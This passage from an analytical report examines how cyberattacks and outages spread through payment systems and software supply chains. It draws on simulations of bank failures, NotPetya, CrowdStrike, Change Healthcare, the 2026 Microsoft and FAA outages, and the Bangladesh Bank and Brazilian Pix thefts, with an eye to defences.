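The 2025 paper applied a slightly modified model to 2020, when the start of the pandemic threw financial markets into turmoil. Averaged over the year, the failure of a top-five bank would have impaired about 40% of the other banks, weighted by their payments. The figure peaked at around 60% in early March. Heavy trading by investors gave banks more payments to make, and the top five banks' share of those payments rose by about 3 percentage points. Those banks' daily payments also grew from about four times their reserves to almost six times.

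Averages understate the risk from a deliberate attack because a planner can wait for a market panic. In the 2018 data, the effect on the worst day for each large bank was about 63% greater than on an average day. Picking those exact days would have required detailed knowledge of private payment records, but anyone can tell from the news when markets are in turmoil.

The length of the outage mattered even more than its timing. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated the shortfall, the amount needed to bring every impaired bank back to its threshold. In March 2020 it would have been about $160 billion after one day and almost $1.5 trillion after five. Across the year, the averages were $120 billion and $1.1 trillion.

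The March figure grows about ninefold while the outage lasts only five times as long, partly because a bank can use up its cushion only once. The bank in the earlier example has $2 billion above its threshold, so missing $3 billion on the first day leaves it $1 billion short. If it misses another $3 billion on each of the next four days, with no cushion left, it ends the week $13 billion short. In the full model, more banks also fall below their thresholds as the outage continues.

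One remedy is for the Federal Reserve to supply the missing money. The modelled damage fell sharply during March 2020, as the Federal Reserve increased banks' reserves by lending heavily and buying assets. This suggests that the extra liquidity protected the system, but the timing fits only partly. The payment-weighted damage started to fall in the first week of March, before reserves grew most, while the unweighted percentage of impaired banks kept rising until the end of the month. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the early lending mainly helped the largest banks.

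A promise of support may help before any money moves, because banks that know about it in advance have less reason to hoard. Money and Banking recommends that the Federal Reserve respond to such an attack by telling every Fedwire participant what has happened, offering unlimited loans and suspending a rule that requires banks to hold liquid assets. This plan is harder to carry out if nobody can tell where the trouble started.

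Lending also has limits in a long outage. Banks have to pledge assets as security for emergency loans, and after several days the affected banks could need to borrow more than their assets can secure. A loan also doesn't repair the records of the bank hit by the outage. If those records no longer show which customers have money, the bank can't safely send their payments, however large its reserves are.

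That makes fast recovery valuable. By the model's March figures, restoring the bank's payments after one day instead of five would reduce the support needed by roughly $1.3 trillion. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest an emergency processor that could send payments for the affected bank, using a recent backup of its data to check who is entitled to pay. Fedwire can already send some payments for a bank in trouble, but it can handle only a prioritised set promptly. An emergency processor would have to check instructions as strictly as the bank does, or a planner could use it to get a false one accepted more easily.

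### Whether large hubs are safer

The model assumes that the attack has succeeded. It estimates how far the harm would reach and how quickly it would grow, but not how likely the attack is to work. A bank could therefore rank first and still be a poor target if it is hard to attack. When the 2025 paper appeared, no cyberattack had caused a crisis across the whole American financial system. This might be because the largest banks are hard to attack, or only because nobody capable had seriously tried.

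The largest banks are probably better defended, because they can spread the cost of a security team over millions of customers and regulators supervise them more strictly. Eisenbach and colleagues make this point, and add that a shared service provider may protect small banks better than those banks could protect themselves. But each client bank has little reason to pay for close checks on the provider, because the benefits go to all of them.

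An example with invented numbers shows when a single hub is the better choice. Suppose one provider serves a whole industry and has a 1% chance each year of suffering a successful attack. The alternative is ten smaller providers, each with a tenth of the customers and a 5% chance. On average, there would be one successful attack every two years among the ten providers, and one every hundred years on the single provider. The single provider is still the worse choice if losing the whole industry at once does more than 50 times as much harm as losing a tenth of it. That is quite possible at a chokepoint, because customers of a failed small provider may be able to move to the other nine, while customers of the only provider have nowhere to go.

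Even a well-defended hub can be exposed to failures elsewhere. Eisenbach and colleagues ran their model in reverse to find groups of smaller banks whose failure would impair one of the top five. A group of domestic banks with less than $10 billion in assets each would have been enough on 23 of 250 days, and a group with between $10 billion and $50 billion each on 101 days. The groups of small banks averaged 24 members, all of which would have had to stop making payments on the right day. Separate attacks are therefore unlikely to cause such a failure, but the risk is greater if the banks share a provider. The researchers recommend better security at small banks and larger reserves at big ones.

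In open-source software, where anyone may use the code for free, size often brings neither money nor supervision, though the argument that hubs are safer assumes it brings both. About half of the 13,000 most-downloaded npm packages have a single maintainer, according to Open Source Security (2025), but nine of the ten packages with more than a billion downloads a month have at least two. On PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues counted one maintainer for 43% of the 730 high-impact packages. They inferred this from who owned each project's code repository, so they may have missed some helpers. Only a third of the 730 had a donation link.

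A popular package may also have nobody maintaining it. *weekend at bernies* (2026) surveyed 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages and classed 48.8% as clearly active. Another 12.1% were unresponsive, meaning that the owner had formally closed the project or that nobody in charge had acted on reports or proposed changes sent in the past year. The condition of the rest was uncertain because they had little recent activity or nobody had contacted them.

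Some inactivity is harmless, because many of the unresponsive packages are a few dozen lines long, were finished years ago, and have little in them to go wrong. But if someone does find a flaw and the only person with publishing rights has disappeared, a fix written by an outsider never reaches the people who install the package. Recoverability at such a hub can therefore be poor even when the flaw is easy to fix.

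Because so much depends on a few packages and people, defenders can greatly reduce risk with limited effort. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 of npm's more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts, measured by the average number of unvetted maintainers each package relies on. Vetting doesn't stop someone from stealing a maintainer's password, so the halving also depends on keeping those 140 accounts secure.

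Current funding is not aimed at the packages that matter most. GitHub Sponsors, which lets users donate to developers, supports the owners of 20,433 PyPI packages. In Tsakpinis and colleagues' model, improving the maintenance of all these packages would bring only 28% of the total benefit, compared with 80% for their 730 packages. Donors seem to choose developers and projects they already like, and the code that most other packages rely on is often little known.

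## Real outages studied as natural experiments

The simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues depend on assumptions about what banks do when payments stop arriving. A cyberattack on an American service provider gives some evidence of what they actually do. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) uses confidential Federal Reserve records to trace the attack's effects. When the provider discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, so for several days the banks that relied on it couldn't send Fedwire payments in their usual way.

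### An attack on a bank service provider

To keep the event confidential, the study omits the provider's name and the attack's date, exact duration and type. In a draft released before publication, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) report that more than 50 banks and other institutions used the provider to send payments. The average customer was in the top tenth of American banks by assets, but the very largest banks were not customers and usually connect to Fedwire directly.

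Payments rise and fall for many reasons, so a drop at the customers alone would not show what the attack did. Kotidis and Schreft compared the change at customers with the change at banks that did not use the provider, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (customers during − customers before) − (others during − others before)

Suppose customers normally send a bank 100 payments a day, and on the day of the attack they send 60. Over the same period, payments to that bank from non-customers fall from 100 to 90. General conditions would explain a fall of 10, and the attack would explain the other 30.

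The study measured the change in payments between each pair of sending and receiving banks from the same weekday a week earlier. It then compared the changes for customers and non-customers paying the same bank on the same day. It used logarithms so that a given percentage change counts equally for large and small flows. The first-day estimate for the value of payments was −0.611, or a fall of 46% (exp(−0.611) − 1). The method assumes that the two groups' payments would have changed in the same way without the attack, and they showed no sign of diverging in the weeks before or after it.

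| Stage of the attack | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value of payments |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days, average | 13% | 20% |
| Last day, all customers | 11% | 18% |
| Last day, only customers still cut off | 27% | 46% |

Kotidis and Schreft credit the provider's repairs with most of the last day's improvement, because customers that were still cut off did about as badly, measured by the value of their payments, as all customers had on the first day. This probably overstates the effect of the repairs, since payments had already recovered considerably in the middle days, when almost no customer had its service back. The banks still cut off at the end may have been the ones that coped worst.

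Before the repairs, customers recovered by using slower methods. They couldn't change providers in time, because rival systems are incompatible and converting a bank from one to another is complicated. Keeping a second provider in reserve would have cost too much. But Fedwire also lets staff enter payments on a web page or give instructions by telephone, usually for no more than three payments per call. Staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove who they were, which slowed the switch. On a normal day 93% of the customers send at least one payment. On the first day of the attack 74% did, and more than 6% sent nothing until it was over.

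The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening when banks asked for more time. Without the late payments, the total value of payments would have fallen 51% on the first day instead of 46%. The extension hardly changed the number of payments, because customers used the evening for their larger ones. When staff can process only a few payments, sending the larger ones first keeps more money moving.

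The customers together normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire. The 46% fall in their payments on the first day therefore disrupted 0.32% of the total (0.46 × 0.7%). If they had found no other way to pay, the whole 0.7% would have stopped.

The 0.32% may be somewhat low. It is based on the 46%, an average across pairs of banks that gives a small flow as much weight as a large one, so it may not describe the total. In the raw records, the value of customers' payments was 72% lower than on the same day a week earlier, and comparisons with two weeks, a month and a year earlier gave similar results. Multiplying 0.7% by 72% gives about 0.5%, so on either estimate the attack disrupted very little of the system's activity.

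### How the shortage reached other banks

Banks that had never used the provider also ran short of money. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that normally came from the provider's customers. About 60% of receiving banks had some exposure, and their average was 15%. On the first day, each extra percentage point of exposure was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in incoming payments. The effect was roughly half as large in the middle days and had disappeared by the last day.

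The exposed banks covered the shortage in different ways. Small banks, especially those with low reserves, became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Many larger banks borrowed from other institutions. The biggest, which regulators require to hold extra liquid assets, drew on their own reserves. The estimate for the biggest banks rests on only 82 observations, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

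Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the disruption spread no further because the exposed banks kept up their own payments, partly by sending more in the evenings. The evidence is a little weaker than that, since they estimate that the exposed banks' payments fell on the first day, a result that only just missed statistical significance. The data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large as the estimate. No chain of further failures was visible, but a small third round of delays could have occurred.

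The draft and the published article seem to differ on whether a sending bank's size mattered. The draft reports that it made almost no difference to the results, whereas the article reports that large banks performed better. This affects how far the findings apply to banks larger than the provider's customers.

### Why the simulated disruption was so much larger

Eisenbach and colleagues' simulations gave averages of 31% for the failure of a top-five bank and 60% for that of a service provider, both far above 0.32%. Those averages measure the size of the banks that ran short of money, while the 0.32% measures payments that did not go out. A few missing payments can leave a very large bank below its threshold, so the simulations would give bigger percentages even if they were perfectly accurate.

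Much of the remaining gap arises because the provider's customers sent only a small share of Fedwire's value. A top-five bank sends about 10% of it on average, 14 times as much as all those customers combined. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the slower payment methods and longer hours cut the disruption by a little more than half. This improvisation was valuable, but it mattered much less than the largest banks being unaffected.

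The real attack is a poor guide to what would happen if one of the largest banks stopped sending payments. Entering payments by hand is practical for a bank that sends a modest number each day. A top-five bank would have to choose a small share to enter by hand, and the rest could exceed everything the provider's customers send.

The event does support some of the model's mechanics. The provider's customers kept receiving money that they couldn't easily pass on, and their reserves rose by 16% relative to those of other banks. Banks with no connection to the provider then ran short, as the model predicts. But they borrowed or used their reserves and kept paying, rather than hoarding as they do in the model's worst version. They had little reason to hoard when the shortage was small and the Federal Reserve would lend, so their response is weak evidence of how they would react to a much bigger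 failure.

### NotPetya and the customers of infected firms

Money is interchangeable, so a bank that runs short can borrow from many lenders, but a factory short of one particular part may have no other supplier. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017, showed how much this difference matters.

Attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The malware spread by itself through the networks of companies that had installed the update, and reached several multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

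Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was among the victims. It reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. According to its chairman, the volume of goods it carried fell by only about 20% in the meantime, because staff did the work by hand.

*Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) measured the harm to companies that bought from the infected firms by comparing their profits before and after the attack with those of similar companies that had no infected supplier. The attackers were targeting Ukraine, so for a customer elsewhere, having a supplier with an office there was largely bad luck. The comparison is fairly convincing because the infection had little to do with how well the customer's business was already doing.

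The customers' profits fell by an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times the losses of the infected firms. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Access to cash helped customers cope, and Kotidis and Schreft note that bank credit lines and trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later, were important. Some customers changed suppliers permanently.

The $7.3 billion probably overstates the loss to the whole economy. When a company can't deliver because its supplier is down, some of its buyers go to a rival, and the rival's profits rise. If the comparison group included such rivals, their gains would also inflate the estimate of harm. Still, a large part of the damage fell on companies whose own computers the program never infected, and a count of infected firms would miss it.

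The effects of the payment attack shrank as they passed from one group of banks to the next, whereas those of NotPetya grew as they spread. The most likely explanation is that specific goods are harder to replace than money, which fits the finding that customers with few alternatives suffered most. To estimate how far a failure will reach, a defender therefore needs to know what the people downstream could use instead, and how soon.

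### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

Repairing the damage from a failure can take much longer than removing its cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of an attack. According to the company's analysis, the update made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Six days later, the company reported that about 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were working again.

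Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still large because Falcon's buyers are mostly organisations, including airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a firm that insures companies against technology failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

The same bad file reached several airlines on the same morning, which created a rough natural experiment. American and United were close to normal within a few days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because the system that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog. The airlines had different numbers of affected computers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of Delta's loss came from its own slow recovery.

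Change Healthcare took months to recover from a cyberattack in February 2024. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American insurers, doctors and pharmacies, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. A criminal group broke in and locked its systems. UnitedHealth disconnected them on 21 February to contain the attack, so claims stopped moving across much of the country. Pharmacy claims were largely working again after about two weeks, and UnitedHealth began restoring its medical claims software after about four. The main claims exchange was not fully restored until November.

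The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March. Of these, 94% reported financial damage and about three-quarters reported a direct effect on patient care. The survey may overstate the damage, because the association lobbies for hospitals and those in difficulty may have been more likely to respond, but the need for help was clearly large. UnitedHealth lent care providers close to $9 billion to replace delayed income. The loans kept clinics solvent while others repaired the system, much as Federal Reserve lending does for banks.

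Clinics could send their claims through a competitor, but many first had to sign contracts and register again with each insurer. Banks that had already arranged access to Fedwire's web page and telephone line could use them right away. This difference is probably one reason a few days of disruption in payments did so little lasting harm, while several weeks of it in health care left some practices struggling to pay their staff. Some of the harm can't be undone. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but the intruders had copied personal data on about 190 million people, and nobody can be sure every copy is gone.

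### What caused the outages of November 2026

Two large outages occurred within about a day of each other in November 2026, one at Microsoft and one in American air traffic control. After talking to more than 50 leaders in government and business, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for the news site Axios, that most of the recent malfunctions seem to have come from attempts to secure systems against future cyberattacks. They name three disruptions, these two and a glitch at the American bank Chase, so "most" would mean at least two of the three.

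Microsoft's outage began around noon on Thursday 12 November and disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services. In a public post four days later, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, traced the failure to a hidden bug in a software change that the company had started to roll out in July (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, traffic rose while server capacity was reduced. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. A system that should have contained the failure also didn't work, according to Endicott (2026, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*).

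Microsoft's tests missed the bug because its laboratories had a different mix of traffic and used less powerful machines than those where the problem was worst. Waiting longer before a full release would not necessarily have helped, since three months of normal use had not revealed the bug. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so a short trial on a small group of machines would probably have exposed the mistake.

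Email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft said it had no evidence of an attack. Its explanation doesn't settle whether VandeHei and Allen are right, because Spiker does not report whether the July change was for security, a new feature, routine maintenance or something else.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. on Friday 13 November. According to the FAA statement reproduced in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, a flood of data had made radar and radio connections unreliable at 17 of the agency's 22 regional control centres. Some radar and radio kept working throughout, and all roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the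 halt.

The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and officials saw no connection with the Microsoft outage (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*).

FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December. A technician was installing a new router at a remote site in Arkansas, where an attempt three weeks earlier had failed. The fibre-optic line there had a flaw, and the router would not configure properly. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages across the network.

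L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre made worse, and says it has taken immediate measures to prevent a repeat. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Each party, including the FAA, has an interest in the answer. The FAA's first statement attributed the instability to its old equipment, not to its modernisation programme. Both that statement and Bedford's testimony could be true if a new device started the flood and old equipment failed under it.

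Slow diagnosis made the stoppage longer. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. The network stabilised once the company blocked traffic from two sites. Duffy later told senators that inadequate monitoring had contributed to the halt, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. L3Harris has promised to invest in better monitoring.

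None of these accounts of the air traffic outage gives security as the reason for the work. L3Harris says it was replacing copper lines that had become "increasingly unsupportable". New equipment may well be more secure than old, but if that makes replacing it an effort to secure the system, nearly every upgrade counts and the claim explains very little. On the evidence so far, the air traffic outage doesn't fit VandeHei and Allen's explanation. For "most" to be right about the three disruptions they name, security work must have led to both the Microsoft outage and the Chase glitch, and the public explanation of the Microsoft outage doesn't establish that it did.

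CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 fits their explanation much better, because the faulty update was part of a security product. Security work can cause outages, and companies that hurry to fix weaknesses will make some mistakes. More broadly, both November outages trace back to a change in a system that had been working. But most changes do no harm. L3Harris says it has moved thousands of sites and connections from copper to fibre, largely without interruption. A company that stopped updating its systems to avoid outages would also leave known weaknesses open.

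## Case reports: fraudulent bank transfers

A fraudulent transfer, unlike an outage, leaves the payment system working normally. Court papers and official statements describe two such thefts in unusual detail, one from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and one through a Brazilian service provider in 2025. In both cases, the thieves easily got false orders accepted but had much more trouble keeping the money.

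### Thirty-five orders from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* reports that on 4 February 2016, intruders in Bangladesh Bank's computers used SWIFT to send the New York Fed 35 transfer orders totaling about $951 million. A 2021 US indictment that blames North Korean hackers gives the same total, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. Bangladesh Bank, however, counts 36 orders.

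| What happened | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders sent orders with valid SWIFT authentication | 35 | $951 million |
| The New York Fed held them back | 30 | $850 million |
| The New York Fed paid, and a Sri Lankan bank returned the money | 1 | $20 million |
| The New York Fed paid, and the money reached four accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |

The New York Fed at first rejected the orders because they didn't name a bank needed to route the money. The intruders corrected and resubmitted them, and five went through automatically, according to a Reuters examination in The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*. The rejection revealed the formatting mistake, which helped the thieves just as it would have helped an honest customer.

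The five orders went through because nobody in New York was checking whether Bangladesh Bank wanted to make them. In a letter to Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, the New York Fed explained that its automated screening covers sanctions breaches and formatting errors, and that its checks are "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer". Fortune (2016) reports that the New York Fed considers its clients and SWIFT primarily responsible for preventing such transfers. SWIFT denied responsibility for any weakness in how Bangladesh Bank had installed and run its connection. Security therefore depended on the computers in Dhaka, and once those had failed, the checks in New York could not distinguish false orders from real ones.

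Luck had a lot to do with stopping the other 30, which made up most of the attempted theft. The sanctions screen, which was meant for a different purpose, flagged several of them, and staff then found the whole group suspicious. According to Reuters' sources, the word "Jupiter" caused the most alarm. It was part of the address of a Philippine bank branch, and also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The sources date this discovery to Friday, while according to the letter staff were already suspicious on Thursday afternoon, but in both accounts the screen stopped the transfers.

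### The attempts to stop and recover the money

At the end of Thursday, the New York Fed messaged Bangladesh Bank to ask about 12 of the orders. It was nearly 4 a.m. on a weekend day in Dhaka, and the intruders had sabotaged the systems that would have received the message. On Saturday, officials in Dhaka called a number on the New York Fed's website but couldn't reach anyone. They also sent four emails and a fax, according to a document described in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. The Daily Star reports that the New York Fed did not ask the banks in Sri Lanka and the Philippines to hold the money, although its staff were already suspicious.

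Staff at the Sri Lankan bank stopped the $20 million payment without being asked and sent the money back. According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), they noticed that the payee's name misspelled "Foundation" and that the sum was unusually large.

The other $81 million went to Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank alleges that an employee there also became suspicious on Friday, and that RCBC froze the accounts that evening, but a senior executive had the freeze lifted about 45 minutes later. Bangladesh Bank sent its requests to stop the payments on Monday, a public holiday in the Philippines, and RCBC read them on Tuesday morning. About $58 million left the accounts on Tuesday before RCBC froze them again in the afternoon, when only $68,000 remained. If these allegations are true, keeping the first freeze in place over the long weekend would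 have saved more than 70% of the $81 million.

RCBC disputes Bangladesh Bank's account. In *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2023), a judge refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage a court decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024) reports that an appeal court dismissed three of the claims a year later and let the rest proceed.

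Recovery through the courts has been slow. Reuters found later in 2016 that most of the $81 million was still missing. A court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025 (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025), but a Bangladeshi court order doesn't by itself move money in the Philippines. The New York case was still open in March 2026, when the same judge ruled on which documents to keep secret (Supreme Court, New York County, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026). In November the deadline for the Bangladeshi investigators' own report slipped for the hundredth time (bdnews24.com, 2026).

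This case report is unusual in including the failed attempts, so it allows a rough estimate of predictability. All 35 orders passed SWIFT's authentication, five (14%) led to a payment, and four (11%) put money where the thieves could withdraw it. These percentages would not apply to another attempt, because all the orders came from one break-in and one alarm stopped most of them together. But they show how much the success rate can vary between stages of the same theft.

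### Thefts through Brazilian providers

Brazil's central bank runs Pix, a payment system that moves money between accounts in seconds, at any hour. Pix carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Many smaller institutions connect to it through a service provider. One provider, C&M Software, had almost 300 institutions on its platform in June 2025.

Early on Monday 30 June, criminals who had gained access to C&M's systems with an insider's help sent Pix payments from its clients' reserve accounts at the central bank. Apura Cyber Intelligence, a Brazilian security company, explains that the settlement system accepted the orders because they carried the right digital signatures and the accounts had enough money. Checking for fraud was the sending institution's job. *The security of Pix and PSTIs*, from the newsletter wfintechs, says the design assumes a high level of trust between the institutions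 and the central bank. The New York Fed made much the same assumption about orders from Dhaka. Neither theft required breaking into the central bank's own systems, and both central banks maintain that nobody did.

Reports still differ on whether six or eight institutions lost money, and their estimates of the total stolen range from R$400 million to R$3 billion (about $72 million to $550 million). An early central bank figure was about R$800 million, according to the Portuguese version of Apura's report published by Latin America's internet address registry (LACNIC, 2025). Three institutions told the police they had lost R$541 million, R$104 million and R$49 million, a total of R$694 million. If those statements are right, the R$400 million estimate is too low, and the central bank's figure is plausible because other victims had not come forward.

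The largest of the three losses was at BMP Money Plus, which provides banking services to other financial firms. The police counted 166 transfers out of its reserve account between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m. BMP learned of them at 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank called to say that R$18 million had just arrived from BMP. A company further down the chain also blocked some suspicious transactions and warned BMP. BMP did not stop the transfers until three hours after the call.

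BMP had recovered about $29 million by 3 July. That is 30% of the loss it reported to the police, or 40% of the smaller figure it first gave. C&M said it had recovered part of the money through Pix's recall procedure. Two weeks later the police recovered about $1 million more, and a court froze nearly $6 million.

The central bank disconnected C&M on the day of the theft. This prevented further false payments through the company but also interrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions, most of which had lost nothing. Service partly resumed on 3 July, at first only on weekdays from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., when staff were more likely to notice something wrong. By 7 July the central bank had suspended seven institutions from Pix on suspicion of receiving stolen money.

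Another provider, Sinqia, suffered a similar attack on 29 August 2025. Intruders attempted more than $130 million in unauthorised Pix transactions involving two institutions, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix* (2025). Sinqia stopped processing Pix payments when it detected the transactions, and the central bank suspended its access. Sinqia's parent company said it had recovered part of the money but did not say how much.

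Early in 2026, Banco do Nordeste, a Brazilian bank, suspended Pix after an attack diverted funds, SB24Horas reports. Three thefts in about seven months suggest that the method did not depend on one badly protected company, though nobody knows how many attempts failed.

### Whether instant payment makes stolen money harder to recover

These cases don't clearly show that instant payment makes recovery much harder. Bangladesh Bank recovered $20 million from the Sri Lankan bank, or 20% of the $101 million that left its account. BMP recovered a larger share within four days, even though the transfers went through a system that settles in seconds.

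The older system could also be fast. By Bangladesh Bank's account, the four payments that reached the Philippines all left New York within about 40 minutes. People had a chance to save the money because most of it then sat at RCBC through a long weekend. Whether stolen money can be recovered seems to depend less on how fast the payment settles than on how long the money stays at a bank that can put a hold on it, and on whether anyone alerts that bank in time.

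Brazil also had the advantage that the sending and receiving institutions were in one country, under a central bank that could suspend any of them within days. Bangladesh Bank had to deal with banks and courts in several countries, where weekends and holidays didn't line up. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of instant payment from the effect of crossing borders.

Instant payment does remove the chance to review an order before paying it. The New York Fed kept $850 million, 89% of what the thieves requested, because staff became suspicious before those orders went out. Pix leaves no time for such a review unless someone deliberately adds a delay. It also runs overnight, when fewer people at the losing bank are watching. A domestic instant system may therefore be worse at stopping stolen money from leaving, even if it is better at recovering it.

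### Securing the sender and checking unusual orders

After the 2016 theft, SWIFT started its Customer Security Programme, which sets minimum security standards for the computers that connect banks to SWIFT's network. Every user must declare each year how far it complies, and other banks can ask to see the declaration before doing business with it. The programme makes it harder to send a false order but does little to help the receiving bank recognise one. Its effect is hard to measure, because a fall in reported thefts could also mean thieves had moved to easier targets, such as payment providers.

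A bank can also compare each order with the customer's past behaviour. According to Reuters, Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months to January 2016, none of them to an individual. The New York Fed looked for unusual patterns, but usually a day after the request. If it had held every order to pay an individual until someone at Bangladesh Bank confirmed it, it would have caught all four payments to the Philippines, worth $81 million, without delaying any of the 285 earlier orders.

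A bank should expect worse results in practice, because this rule was chosen with knowledge of the theft, and a planner who knew the rule could avoid triggering it. The rule would also have missed the $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, which went to an organisation. But it would probably have flagged few of this customer's genuine orders. When an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, a rough upper limit on its true rate is 3/*n*, so fewer than about 1% of Bangladesh Bank's genuine orders were likely to be payments to individuals. Other customers may pay individuals more often, so each would need its own rule.

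Federal Reserve Financial Services now offers a check that the payee's name matches the account. Such a check would probably not have helped, because the four accounts in the Philippines were in the names given in the payment orders.

### Second channels and delays

Confirmation works only if it reaches the customer by a route that the intruder doesn't control. The New York Fed sent its questions through SWIFT, to the same systems that the intruders had sabotaged. It has since set up a 24-hour telephone line for its roughly 250 account holders, mostly central banks, a source told Reuters. An official in Dhaka can now call on a Saturday, but the New York Fed still doesn't have to wait for an answer before it pays. Holding unusual orders until the customer confirms them would protect accounts much better, but it would sometimes delay genuine payments over a weekend.

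The length of a delay also matters. If the New York Fed had held every order for 24 hours, the hold would have ended on Friday, and officials in Dhaka didn't raise the alarm until Saturday. A delay that lasted until the customer had completed a full working day would have given Bangladesh Bank time to object. Delaying every order that long would make the account far less useful for urgent payments, which is a good reason to delay only unusual orders.

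In Brazil, an institution that receives a Pix payment and suspects fraud can hold the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates (Banco Central do Brasil, *Relatório de Gestão do Pix*, 2025). Until September 2025 this applied only to individuals' accounts, but it now covers businesses too. BMP's money went to 29 companies as well as 79 individuals before the change, so the receiving institutions could not have used this hold on the companies' share. An honest shop may occasionally wait three days for its money, but most payments still arrive in seconds because the hold requires a specific suspicion.

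### Transfer limits

In September 2025 the Brazilian central bank also limited each payment to R$15,000 (about $2,800) for institutions that it had not yet authorised or that connect through a provider. Its settlement system automatically rejects anything larger, so the limit does not rely on staff at the institution under attack.

The BMP theft involved 166 transfers averaging about R$3.3 million each, according to police figures. Under the limit, stealing the same amount would have taken more than 36,000 transfers, or two every second for five hours. Software can send payments that fast, so the limit works best if something also reacts to the unusual volume. Since December 2025 the central bank has offered institutions automatic warnings when their settlement account runs low or shows unusual activity, and a way to block the account themselves. Such a warning might have alerted BMP before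 another bank did, two hours after the theft began. Blocking one account would also be much less disruptive than disconnecting almost 300 institutions.

The limit hardly affects most people, since 71% of Pix payments are for R$100 or less. Companies are more likely to notice it. Although most payments are small, the average in 2025 was about R$440, so a small number of large payments must account for much of the total value. Payments between businesses made up 47% of the total. A firm that regularly pays suppliers R$60,000 would have to split each payment or use an account elsewhere.

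The burden also falls mostly on smaller institutions. Large financial technology companies such as Nu and Mercado Pago escaped the rule because they control subsidiaries that the central bank had already authorised, according to Bloomberg's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025). For institutions that connect through a provider, the limit applies until the provider meets new standards. The central bank later extended the providers' deadline from four months to eight, SB24Horas reports. This eases their transition but leaves their clients under the limit for longer.

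### Recall procedures

Pix has had a recall procedure since 2021. When a victim reports fraud, the receiving institution blocks whatever remains in the account and returns it if the fraud is confirmed. At first the procedure reached only the first account to receive the money, so it failed once the money had moved on. Since 2026 institutions have been able to trace the money through later accounts and block it there. Since October 2025 customers have also been able to start a claim from their bank's app, which saves time when a delay of minutes can make the money harder to recover.

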